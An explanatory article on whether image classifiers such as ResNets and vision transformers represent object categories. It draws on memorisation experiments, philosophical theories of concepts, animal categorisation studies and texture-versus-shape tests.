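# What vision classifiers represent about object categories, and how probing shows it

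## How an image classifier works, and why a correct label is not enough

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "goldfish", "school bus" or "Siberian husky". Most current classifiers are artificial neural networks. A training procedure adjusts millions of numerical settings in the network until its labels agree with labels that people have given, so nobody has to write down rules for telling a bus from a goldfish.

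A network can label dogs correctly without having a category-level representation of dogs, which is an internal state that all sorts of dogs cause, that other things do not, and that leads to the label "dog". The network might instead rely on grass in the background, the texture of fur, or a mix of unrelated cues. A particular network may have a category-level representation, but accuracy alone does not show that it does. Researchers have therefore looked inside networks, using several methods that differ a good deal in what they can establish.

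### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet networks, which take in a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. These pass through a stack of layers, each made of many small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, commonly one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. An image's activation vector at a layer is the list of activations that the layer produces for that image. A vector of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, called the layer's activation space, so every image has a position in that space.

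ResNets are convolutional networks. Each unit in a convolutional layer takes its input from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions. The same weights apply at every place in the image, so if a unit detects vertical edges in one corner, other units detect them everywhere else. In the 50-layer ResNet, the grid of positions shrinks in stages from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7, while the number of values at each position grows from 64 to 2,048. The network then averages over the 49 positions of the final grid, which leaves one vector of 2,048 numbers for the whole image.

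Everything up to this vector is the encoder. What remains is the classification head, a single layer that holds one list of weights $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$ for each label $k$. From the activation vector $h$ it computes a score for each label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

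The label with the highest probability is the network's answer.

Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The usual training set is ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and another 50,000 images for checking the result. Each training step feeds in a batch of images (256 for He and colleagues), measures the error as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce this error. He and colleagues repeated this step up to 600,000 times. A combination of several of their networks left the correct label out of its five best guesses for only 3.57% of ImageNet's test images. The error depends only on the final probabilities, so any internal arrangement that produces the same probabilities has the same error.

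The other common design is the vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from networks for text. It cuts the image into square patches. If each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. A learned transformation turns each patch into a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the smallest version, 1,280 in the largest), and the network adds a learned code for the patch's position. The network also adds a vector that represents no patch, called the class token or CLS token, to the start of the sequence. In each of 12 to 32 layers, self-attention updates every vector with information from all the others. The classification head uses only the final state of the CLS token, which serves as the summary of the image.

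Very little about images is built into this design. A convolutional network is built to treat neighbouring pixels as related, whereas a transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformer on ImageNet without strong safeguards against overfitting, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size. The largest version reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet after training on 303 million labelled images from an internal Google collection, followed by some further training on ImageNet.

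### Encoders trained without labels

An encoder can also learn from captions rather than class labels. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions from the web, according to *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026). It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. CLIP can then classify an image without further training by comparing its vector with the vectors of short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest.

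The remaining method, self-supervised learning, trains the network on an artificial task using only images. In Meta's DINO family, the network learns, roughly, to produce the same output for one crop of a picture as a slowly changing copy of itself produces for another crop. With a linear layer added on top and trained with labels, the original DINO reached up to 80.1% accuracy on ImageNet, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). By the third version, self-supervised encoders had caught up with the level at which label-trained and caption-trained encoders had levelled off on this test, as *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) shows. Some encoders combine caption training with self-supervision, and *TIPSv2* (2026) lists SigLIP 2, a successor to CLIP-style models, among them.

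A self-supervised encoder does not output labels until someone adds a classification head. Meta released an ImageNet head only for the largest DINOv3 model, so *CanViT* (2026) trained heads for five smaller ones. Each head is a linear layer that takes the CLS vector from the encoder's last layer, and the encoder itself was left unchanged.

If a network trained with labels puts dogs and cats in different regions of its activation space, it has done what it was trained to do. DINO's training task uses no category labels, so if DINO also separates dogs from cats, the separation must come from regularities in the pictures. However, human categories can still influence which pictures are used for training. Siméoni and colleagues included ImageNet images in DINOv3's training data, and people had gathered those images class by class.

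### Training on labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much a perfect score on the training images reveals. They replaced every training label in standard image collections with one drawn at random from the list of categories. Their updated version of the paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), gives the example of a dog picture labeled "airplane". The researchers then trained ordinary networks on these random labels, which stayed fixed throughout training, using the same settings as for the true labels.

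They worked with ImageNet and with CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of 50,000 training images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes. On ImageNet they trained Inception V3, a convolutional network. On CIFAR-10 they trained a smaller version of Inception, a small version of AlexNet (another convolutional network), and several simpler networks without convolutional layers. To keep the rows comparable, the figures below are for the two Inception networks trained without the usual aids to generalisation, such as random cropping of the images.

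| Network and collection | Labels | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the network reproduced all 50,000 random labels. On ImageNet, it reproduced more than 95% of well over a million, and Zhang and colleagues thought some tuning would probably have raised this to 100%. Training took only a little longer than with true labels. The networks also fitted the CIFAR-10 labels when random noise replaced the pictures. They began to fit these sooner than real pictures with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of dogs do.

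The images labeled "airplane" in such an experiment share nothing but the label, so the network has no category to find, yet it still scores perfectly. It has learned something that works like a lookup table. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very small network, with two layers and $2n + d$ weights, can give any chosen outputs to $n$ images of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 weights, compared with 1.65 million in their small Inception. The construction projects the images onto a line so that each lands at a different point, and gives the network one unit per image, with a threshold just below that image's point. A unit outputs zero for every image below its threshold, so the units' weights can be set one at a time, going up the line, to give each image its required label without changing the outputs for earlier images. The proof shows only that suitable weights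 exist, but in the experiments ordinary training found weights with the same effect.

### What accuracy on new images adds

Memorised labels do not help with pictures outside the training set, which is why the networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on new images. A network that correctly labels 60% of unfamiliar ImageNet pictures, where guessing would give 0.1%, must therefore have done more than memorise. It may still have memorised a lot. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks reproduced every training label, including the false ones, and their errors on new images rose gradually with the share of false labels. One network can evidently both memorise exceptions and learn regularities that apply to new images.

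So an accurate network relies on something that training images and new images share, but its accuracy does not reveal what that is. Test images normally come from the same source as training images, so whatever accompanies a label in one set tends to accompany it in the other. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, lists features that a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes. It could use the object's shape, which comes close to defining the class. It could use cues that people also use, such as laces, or cues that people ignore, such as a fine texture typical of knitwear. Or it could use colours and backgrounds that happen to go with sweaters in this one collection. This last kind is the clearest case of a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what makes something a member of the category.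 A standard example is a network that separates huskies from wolves by the snow behind them.

Training pushes the network towards the most probable label given the pixels, whether the evidence comes from the animal or its background. Snow that reliably appears with one animal is therefore good evidence for that animal's label. As a result, two networks can agree on every test image but reach their labels in completely different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, makes this one of its main arguments against judging a system by its outputs alone.

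### What would count as representing a category

If a model's outputs can't show what it represents, we need a standard for judging its internal parts. The philosopher Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that a part of a model represents a learned concept. First, the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept, which he calls coactivation. Second, removing or manipulating the part removes or changes the concept's functional role, which is what the concept does in the model's predictions. The part can be a single unit, a set of weights, or any other combination of components. In his example, a part of a network represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds, and if the network without it fails at sums it could do before.

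Taken literally, these conditions are too broad. First-layer units that respond to edges are active for every photograph of a dog, since every photograph contains edges, and without them the network would label dogs badly. But it would label everything else badly too, and nobody would want to say that edge detectors represent dogs. To represent dogs, a part of the network must also be inactive for cats and buses, and removing it must mainly harm the labeling of dogs. Freiesleben presumably intends this, since he holds that a concept applies to some objects and not to others.

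With that amendment, coactivation raises two separate questions. The first is whether the category is decodable, meaning that someone could tell from a given layer's activation vectors whether the picture shows a dog. The standard method is to train a simple classifier, known as a probe, on the vectors. At the last layer of an accurate network, the category must be decodable, because the classification head already decodes it with a weighted sum. The question is more interesting at earlier layers, or in encoders trained without labels. The probe also has to be tested on new images. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, the training images' labels can be decoded perfectly from the last layer even though they were assigned at random.

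The other question is whether the classifier uses the same internal state for varied members of the category. Suppose the head's "dog" score puts a weight of 2 on each of two entries in the activation vector, one that responds to fur and one that responds to leads and collars. A picture with the values 3 and 0 on these entries scores 6, and so does a picture with the values 0 and 3. The classifier labels both "dog", and a probe would decode the category from both, yet the two pictures have no internal state in common. A category-level representation would have to be the same for a poodle on a sofa, a wolfhound in the rain and perhaps a pencil drawing of either.

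The last question, about functional role, is whether the network uses the state when it produces its label. A network trained only to tell indoor from outdoor scenes might well produce activation vectors from which a probe can pick out the pictures with dogs, even though its answers never depend on whether there is a dog. Barez and colleagues also distinguish what a probe can decode from how the network computes its answer. A claim about the computation needs an intervention, in which the researcher changes the internal state and checks whether the output changes with it.

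## What it takes to recognise something as a member of a kind

Freiesleben's two conditions concern parts of a network. Philosophers have long asked a related question about whole creatures, which is how recognising something as a dog differs from reacting reliably to dogs. Recognising something as a dog means placing it in a kind, a class whose members belong together for a reason beyond looking alike. Dogs share an ancestry and a biology, and school buses share a purpose. A creature might pick out every dog it meets without understanding what makes them dogs, and philosophers disagree about how much of this understanding recognition requires.

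### Reacting to red things and calling them red

Iron rusts in some surroundings and not in others, so in a thin sense it sorts them into two classes, though nobody would say it knows anything about them. Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation*, uses this example to illustrate what he calls a reliable differential responsive disposition, a steady tendency to respond in one way to one sort of thing and differently to others. Thermostats and land mines have such tendencies, and so would a parrot that had learnt to squawk "That's red" whenever it saw something red. Brandom holds that even if the parrot were exactly as accurate as a person reporting colours, only the person would be applying the concept red.

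His reason is that the person can use the response in reasoning. Someone who calls a ball red has to accept that it is coloured, cannot also call it green, and can support the claim by saying that the ball is scarlet. The parrot does not connect these claims. On this view, called inferentialism, a response expresses a concept only if it can be a reason for other claims and other claims can be reasons for or against it. Having the concept is a practical skill of knowing what follows from a claim and what would be evidence for it. Nobody could therefore have just one concept, or only concepts that are useful solely for labelling what is in view. Brandom adds that the speaker must endorse the claim, and so take on a commitment that other people can challenge.

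This account develops that of Wilfrid Sellars, whose 1950s essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* contains the slogan that all awareness of sorts and resemblances "is a linguistic affair". Sellars thinks the words "This is green" express knowledge only if speakers reliably tend to say them when looking at something green in normal conditions, and know that their own reports are reliable signs of green things. The reliability gives a report its authority, since a listener can infer from it that something green is there, but speakers must also recognise that authority. Sellars therefore rejects what the philosopher H. H. Price had criticised as the "thermometer view", on which the reliable tendency is enough. On his account, nobody can know by looking that one thing is green without knowing a good deal else.

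This seems to make it impossible to begin acquiring observational knowledge, because knowing that one's reports are reliable depends on earlier observations, which would themselves have required such knowledge. Sellars replies that the earlier episodes need not have been knowledge when they happened. A child picks up the habit of saying "green" around green things and later, after learning more of the language, remembers those occasions and can cite them as evidence. For Sellars, calling a state knowledge means placing it in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say.

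A story from the same essay, retold by Brandom, shows how the extra knowledge helps. John sells ties and can name their colours reliably. After his shop gets electric lights, he finds that ties he calls green indoors are often blue in daylight. He still feels inclined to call them green, but he learns to say that a tie "looks green", which doesn't commit him to its being green. A parrot with John's original tendency would keep squawking "green" under the electric lights. John can distinguish looking green from being green because he knows something about when his responses mislead him.

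### Pigeons that sort photographs

Brandom's parrot is imaginary, but psychologists have trained real birds to do something similar. In 1976 Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable reported that pigeons could reliably tell photographs with trees from photographs without them. Some took this as evidence that pigeons have the concept of a tree. *What Frege asked Alex the parrot* (Nelson, 2020) quotes Allen and Hauser's reply that a person could learn to sort distributors from other car engine parts by their shapes, but we would not want to say that this person had the concept of a distributor. The person might not know that a distributor sends current to the spark plugs, or even that it has a function.

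Similarity alone can explain much of this sorting. *Varieties of Natural Concepts* (Hampton, 2024) describes a typical experiment, in which a pigeon learns that pecking a key brings food when one picture is showing and a break without food when another is. How readily it pecks at a new picture then depends on how closely that picture resembles the rewarded one. Success on new pictures therefore does not by itself rule out an explanation based on resemblance.

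*Deep Networks as Models of Human and Animal Categorization* (Love, Guest and colleagues, 2017) discusses an experiment in which Levenson and colleagues taught pigeons to separate images of normal breast tissue from images of cancerous tissue. The pigeons did about as well as people on new images, but what they had learnt did not carry over to images at a different magnification. Their accuracy also dropped considerably on greyscale images, though it stayed above chance and improved with further training. Cancerous tissue remains cancerous at any magnification, so whatever the pigeons had learnt to detect depended on how the tissue looked in the training images.

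Love and colleagues then considered a second task, in which pigeons learned to tell normal from abnormal heart scans. They showed the same scans to an Inception-v3 network whose output labels were everyday classes such as "moped" and "jellyfish", with none for healthy or damaged hearts. They could distinguish the two groups of scans using the network's output, but also using its lower layers and even the input. The task therefore doesn't require a representation as abstract as one of shape. Success at it is no reason to credit the pigeons with more than sensitivity to simple visual properties, though the result doesn't establish which cues they used.

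### Standards that do not require language

On an inferentialist view, the pigeons lack the concept of a tree because they do not make claims and so cannot treat one claim as a reason for another. That standard excludes human infants and every animal without language. Several philosophers have proposed standards that an animal could meet but that still require more than accurate sorting.

*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) sets out two of them. The first comes from Elisabeth Camp, who thinks that philosophers' and psychologists' uses of "concept" share the core idea that concepts recombine systematically. For example, a dog might treat a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treat a third dog as a threat. A single fixed reaction to each animal would not produce this behaviour. The first dog seems to have representations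 of each of the other two and of each role, and to be able to combine them in different ways. The pigeons' pecking gives no sign of such recombination, because the experiment calls for one response to one class.

Camp's example allows a simpler explanation, since the second dog may look different when it is about to attack, and each appearance might trigger its own reaction. This explanation is harder to maintain given her other condition, that a creature must be able to use its representations when the things they stand for are absent. Many animals can do this, for instance when they take a new route to a distant place that has something they want. Shea (2022) notes that experiments on concepts mostly study categorisation, because participants can then respond to a stimulus. But people also use concepts to plan, or to work out what is true, when nothing in view has prompted the thought.

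Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels developed the other standard around a real parrot, an African grey named Alex. Irene Pepperberg worked with him for thirty years, and he learned labels for more than fifty objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to six. As Nelson describes the training, Alex watched two people handle an object that interested him. One asked the other questions such as "what colour?", handed over the object as a reward for a right answer, and scolded the other person and hid the object after a wrong one. The two sometimes swapped roles, and Alex joined in.

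Pepperberg tested more than whether Alex could name objects. She showed him pairs of objects and asked in what respect they were the same or different. The right answer to "what's same?" is "colour" for a red square and a red triangle, but "shape" for a red square and a green square. The red square is in both pairs, so a fixed response to it could not produce both answers. She also tested Alex on objects he had never seen and on colours that had not come up in the test before.

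Newen and Bartels drew up four conditions for having a simple perceptual concept such as red:

1. The creature represents the property in a stable way across a range of objects.
2. It can also represent other properties of the same object.
3. It can pick out the relevant property itself, even when the property does not stand out.
4. The concept has a place in what they call a minimal semantic net, so that red belongs with the other colours and not with, say, signals to stop.

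Under Boge's fourth condition, a creature with the concept red also needs the concept of a contrasting colour, such as green, and of two contrasting properties of another type, such as round and square. It must be able to combine each colour with each shape, which gives four possible objects, and it must treat red and green as mutually exclusive, and likewise round and square. Red then has a definite place among the creature's other concepts. The pigeons may satisfy the first condition for trees to some extent, but the sorting task doesn't test the other three. The questions Alex answered about sameness and difference test all of them.

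Newen and Bartels hold that a creature meets the standard if crediting it with these abilities is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour, so the answer depends on how good the other explanations are. If resemblance explains everything the pigeons do, there is no reason to credit them with a concept. Alex's behaviour is much harder to explain by resemblance.

Inferentialists could accept all this and still deny that Alex understood his words. Nelson grants that the tests with colours and shapes would probably not persuade them, and looks instead at Alex's use of numbers. He starts from the logician Gottlob Frege's point that "how many?" always means "how many of what?" The same objects may be one pack or fifty-two cards. To answer correctly, Alex had to connect the number with the category he was counting, and Nelson regards this as grasping an inferential link between two concepts.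 Nelson also considers the worry that Alex might have been responding to unintended cues from people, as the horse Clever Hans did when he seemed to do arithmetic, and replies that Pepperberg controlled for such cues in many ways.

Nelson's argument is more convincing for the half of Brandom's account that concerns links between concepts, because counting by category does suggest such links. It is less clear that Alex undertook commitments that others could ask him to defend, although Nelson points out that Alex's training was a social exchange with questions and corrections.

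*The Nonlinguistic Mind* makes a more general case against tying concepts to language, using two arguments. The first is that crows and amazon parrots can pass relational matching tests. In one such test, the animal sees two identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one, when neither pair contains the original shape. It cannot choose by matching the shapes themselves, so success suggests that it is aware of sameness. The second is that if concepts required language, nobody could explain how a child first acquires any. Sellars would reply that the second argument assumes what he denies, that children are already dimly aware of the sorts of things they are learning words for. He thinks that at first they have only habits of response.

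### Finding the same kind again

On the accounts discussed so far, being able to tell Fs from other things is not enough to have the concept of an F. Ruth Millikan gives the ability to recognise things a larger role. She calls the things we can recognise in this way "substances", meaning things for which what we learn on one occasion carries over to others because of some real connection between them. A substance can be an individual, such as a particular dog, or a kind, such as dogs. Someone who learns that one daisy closes at night can expect the next daisy to do the same, because the two share a common biology. By contrast, the class of red things that weigh less than a kilogram is easy to define, but we can learn almost nothing about the rest from one member.

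Giunchiglia and Bagchi (2021), in *Object Recognition as Classification via Visual Properties*, adapt this account for computer vision. They treat a concept of a substance as an ability to recognise it again across encounters, each of which gives only a partial view. A camera might film a daisy first from the side and later from above, and the system has to treat both as views of one thing. They distinguish this from the ability to describe and classify the daisy using words. An ability in this sense also has a function, so calling a paper flower a daisy is a failure of the ability rather than just another output.

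Millikan's standard is lower than Brandom's, since it requires no exchange of reasons, but it requires more than accurate sorting. The point of recognising a kind again is to use what one learned about it last time. An experiment in which a pigeon only ever pecks for food does not show whether the pigeon does anything like this with trees.

In the late 1990s, Jerry Fodor argued that the ability to recognise good examples of a concept is not part of having it, even for the concept red. His argument was based on how concepts combine. Anyone who has the concepts pet and fish, and can combine concepts, has the concept pet fish. So whatever is essential to having the two simple concepts should be enough, when combined, for having the complex one. But the ability to recognise good examples does not combine in this way. A person might recognise typical pets, such as cats and dogs, and typical fish,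 such as trout, and still fail to recognise a goldfish as a typical pet fish, since it is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish.

The argument is weakest in its step from simple concepts to complex ones. A defender of recognitional concepts could say that having the concept red requires being able to recognise red things, whereas having a complex concept requires only having its parts and understanding how they fit together. In that case, the failure with goldfish shows nothing about red. Fodor would answer that whatever is required for having a simple concept must also contribute to having a larger concept that contains it, and the ability to recognise things appears to contribute nothing.

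If no ability is essential, something else must make a person's state a concept of dogs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cognitive scientists mostly take concepts to be mental representations, partly because this helps to explain how people can think an unlimited number of different thoughts. Quilty-Dunn, who follows Fodor on this point, argues that concepts are representations of a certain sort and that having them requires no particular mental ability. He therefore rejects Camp's condition that a creature must be able to use its concepts when no stimulus is present. In his view, perception itself represents objects in a sentence-like form made up of concepts, and it does so before a creature can use those representations to reason. On such a view, behavioural tests give evidence about whether a creature has a concept, but they don't define what it is to have one.

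Some of this disagreement is about how to use the word "concept". Shea, in *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, treats it as a theoretical term that people can define in several ways. A minimal definition might require only the capacity to combine representations freely, in which case young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals would have concepts. A richer one might add working memory, the control of attention and access to large stores of information, all of which contribute to human reasoning. Shea recommends stating which set of features one means and what those features explain.

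### Looking like a member and being one

All of these accounts need some view of what makes something a dog, and hence of what a recogniser would have to get right. Membership may be a matter of resemblance. Posner and Keele studied such categories in 1968. As Hampton describes, they made two patterns of nine randomly placed dots each, then assigned other patterns to category A or B according to which of the two they resembled more. People learned the categories fairly easily if the two original patterns were different enough. They could also classify those two patterns, called prototypes, even without having seen them during training.

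A few years later Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis applied the idea to everyday categories such as fruit, sport and furniture. No list of features seems to fit all sports and nothing else, but each sport has much in common with many others. According to prototype theory, people classify a thing by how well it matches the typical features of a category, which makes some members better examples than others. If being a dog were only a matter of matching typical features, a recogniser would need only a good measure of resemblance, and a well-trained pigeon might come close to having one.

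For biological kinds, however, resemblance can mislead. Bats look little like whales, but both are mammals. Even children come to think that appearance does not determine what kind of animal something is. In the 1980s the psychologist Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had dyed black with a white stripe and fitted with a sac of smelly liquid, and showed them a picture of the result, which looked exactly like a skunk. The youngest children mostly said it was now a skunk, while older ones, at around nine or ten, mostly said it was still a raccoon. When the doctors in the story turned a coffeepot into a bird feeder, children of all ages tended to accept the change. The older children apparently took an animal's kind to depend on its insides or its origin, and an artefact's kind to depend on its form and use.

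Keil's experiments are about what people believe, whereas Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke made a claim about what words refer to. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and fills its lakes, but has a different chemical composition from H₂O. He argued that the liquid would not be water, even if nobody could tell the two apart. Kripke argued similarly that an animal could look just like a tiger and not be one, if it had the internal structure of a reptile. For such natural kinds, membership depends on an underlying nature that people may not discover until they have used the word for centuries, if they ever do.

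This view, called externalism, also changes what counts as having a concept. Hampton mentions that many psychology undergraduates appear to believe that spiders are insects. An externalist would say they have the concept of a spider, because their word picks out the right animals, but hold a false belief about those animals. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" still referred to elms because some people in his community could tell them apart. The parrot example suggests that responding accurately is not enough for having a concept, and Putnam's example suggests that it is not necessary either.

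Externalism fits some categories better than others. Hampton argues that words whose reference depends on the nature of things are fairly rare in everyday speech, and that even the names of animals and illnesses often have looser everyday meanings. Some scientific categories also depend partly on decisions. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted to change the definition of "planet", so that the word no longer applied to Pluto. The standard for recognising a husky may therefore differ from the standard for a sweater. If a kind has an underlying nature, a photograph can provide only evidence of membership, and recognising something as a member involves allowing that it might look right and still not belong.

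### Extension and meaning

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), the philosopher Tim Räz applies part of this debate to networks, using a distinction that goes back to Frege. The extension of a concept is everything that falls under it, so the extension of "cat" is all the cats. Its meaning is what someone who understands the concept knows about those things, for example that a cat is an animal and usually has four legs and fur. People who label training pictures use the meaning to decide which ones to call "cat". The network receives only the labelled pictures, which are a sample of the extension.

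Two concepts with different meanings can apply to exactly the same examples in a collection, as "husky" and "dog on snow" do if every husky in the pictures stands on snow and no other dog does. So the pigeons' accuracy shows that their pecking matches the extension of "tree" across the photographs in the experiment, but not what they took the photographs they pecked at to have in common.

Räz uses an undemanding notion of concept, which is tied to abilities and does not require consciousness. A network has the extension of "cat" to the degree that its activation patterns respond to cats and not to other things. To have the meaning, it must also represent some of the relations between being a cat and having fur, paws or a head. This requirement resembles Brandom's but is much weaker. If a unit sensitive to fur raises a network's score for "cat", that could be evidence, on Räz's approach, that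 the network represents a relation between having fur and being a cat. It would not be enough for Brandom, because the network does not treat fur as a reason that it could offer or that someone else could dispute.

The table sets out what each account would ask of something that recognises dogs, and whether sorting photographs accurately would be enough.

| Account | What recognising a dog as a dog would take | Is accurate sorting enough? |
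|---|---|---|
| Inferentialism | Treating "it's a dog" as a reason for some claims ("it's an animal") and against others ("it's a cat"), and answering for it when challenged | No |
| Camp's recombination | Combining the representation of dogs freely with others, and using it when no dog is present | No |
| Newen and Bartels's minimal semantic net | Contrasting dogs with another kind, representing other properties of the same animal, and attending to whichever is relevant | No |
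| Millikan's reidentification | Finding dogs again under varied conditions, so that lessons from one apply to the next | Only for the first part, and only if the conditions vary |
| Fodor's representations | Having a mental representation of dogs, with no particular ability required | No, though it may be evidence |
| Prototype theory | Judging how closely something matches a typical dog | Yes, if the sorting follows that match |
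| Externalism about natural kinds | Having a concept that refers to the kind itself, and treating appearance as fallible evidence of membership | No |
| Extension alone | Responding alike to all dogs and differently to everything else | Yes, for the range of cases tested |
| Extension and meaning | Also representing some of what is true of dogs, such as that they are animals | No |

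## What a classifier's successes and errors on altered images show

Changing the magnification and colour of the tissue images gave some idea of which cues the pigeons had been using. Researchers test image classifiers in the same way, by changing one aspect of a picture, such as its texture or background, and seeing whether the label changes. Such tests can expose shortcuts, and most can be run without access to the network's activations.

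### Cat shapes with elephant skin

The best-known test uses images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 such images using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. For an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%. The networks had correctly labelled all the source pictures, so they could recognise both the cat and the elephant skin when each appeared alone.

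Ten people and four convolutional networks assigned the images to 16 everyday categories. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape for people, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Many answers matched neither cue, and Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

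Geirhos and colleagues suspected that classifying ImageNet pictures requires little knowledge of shape. To test this, they repainted every picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a ResNet-50 on the results. On conflict images, which combine the shape of one category with the texture of another, this network classified by shape 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came from the training pictures, not the convolutional design.

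### Labelling from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks called BagNets to test how well a classifier can do without any information about overall shape. A BagNet is a ResNet-50 in which most of the 3 by 3 filters are replaced by 1 by 1 filters, so that each unit in the last convolutional layer receives input from only a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network computes a score for every label from each square separately and then averages each label's scores across the squares, so the squares' positions relative to one another have no effect on the result.

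With 17-by-17-pixel squares, the network's top five guesses included the correct label for 80.5% of ImageNet's test images, about the same as AlexNet. With 33-by-33-pixel squares, the figure was 87.6%. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 93%.

Because the scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which squares produced a label. Some of the strongest evidence for "tench", a fish, came from fingers in front of a greenish background, since anglers like to be photographed holding their catch. The network recognised book jackets mainly by the text on them, and confused them with printed T-shirts and websites.

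BagNets prove that local evidence is enough for high accuracy on ImageNet. Whether ordinary networks work this way is a separate matter, and Brendel and Bethge tested it by covering parts of the image. Let $z(x)$ be a network's score for a label on image $x$, let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be copies of the image with one patch covered in each, and let $x_{12}$ be a copy with both covered. For a BagNet, as long as the patches are far enough apart,

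$$z(x) - z(x_{12}) = \big[z(x) - z(x_1)\big] + \big[z(x) - z(x_2)\big].$$

In words, the loss from covering both patches equals the sum of the losses from covering each one alone. Five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bicycle" than an actual bicycle does, because it ignores whether a frame sits between the wheels. VGG-16 came close to this rule for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. After a texture-synthesis program scrambled the layout of the images, it still labelled 79.4% of them correctly, down from 90.1%. Deeper and more accurate networks departed further from the rule, so the BagNet description fits them less well than it fits VGG-16.

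### Taking a cue away

A conflict image shows which of two cues a network follows when they disagree, but not how much it needs either one in an ordinary photograph, where they agree. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) used this distinction to challenge Geirhos and colleagues in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They also criticised the images and the procedure. Style transfer had spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture cue covered more of the image. The supposed textures still contained colours and pieces of outline. The human participants had answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

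Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks labelled 800 pictures from 16 categories. Each figure below is a person's or network's accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of their accuracy on the originals.

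| Viewer | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
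| CLIP's vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept four fifths of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture, but just over a quarter when the finer grid broke up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

Comparisons between the columns are less reliable than they look because the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, whereas the finer shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet, which could themselves confuse a network. Comparisons within a column are more reliable because people and networks were tested on the same images. They show that a basic ResNet-50 handles both broken local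 shapes and smoothed textures much worse than people do.

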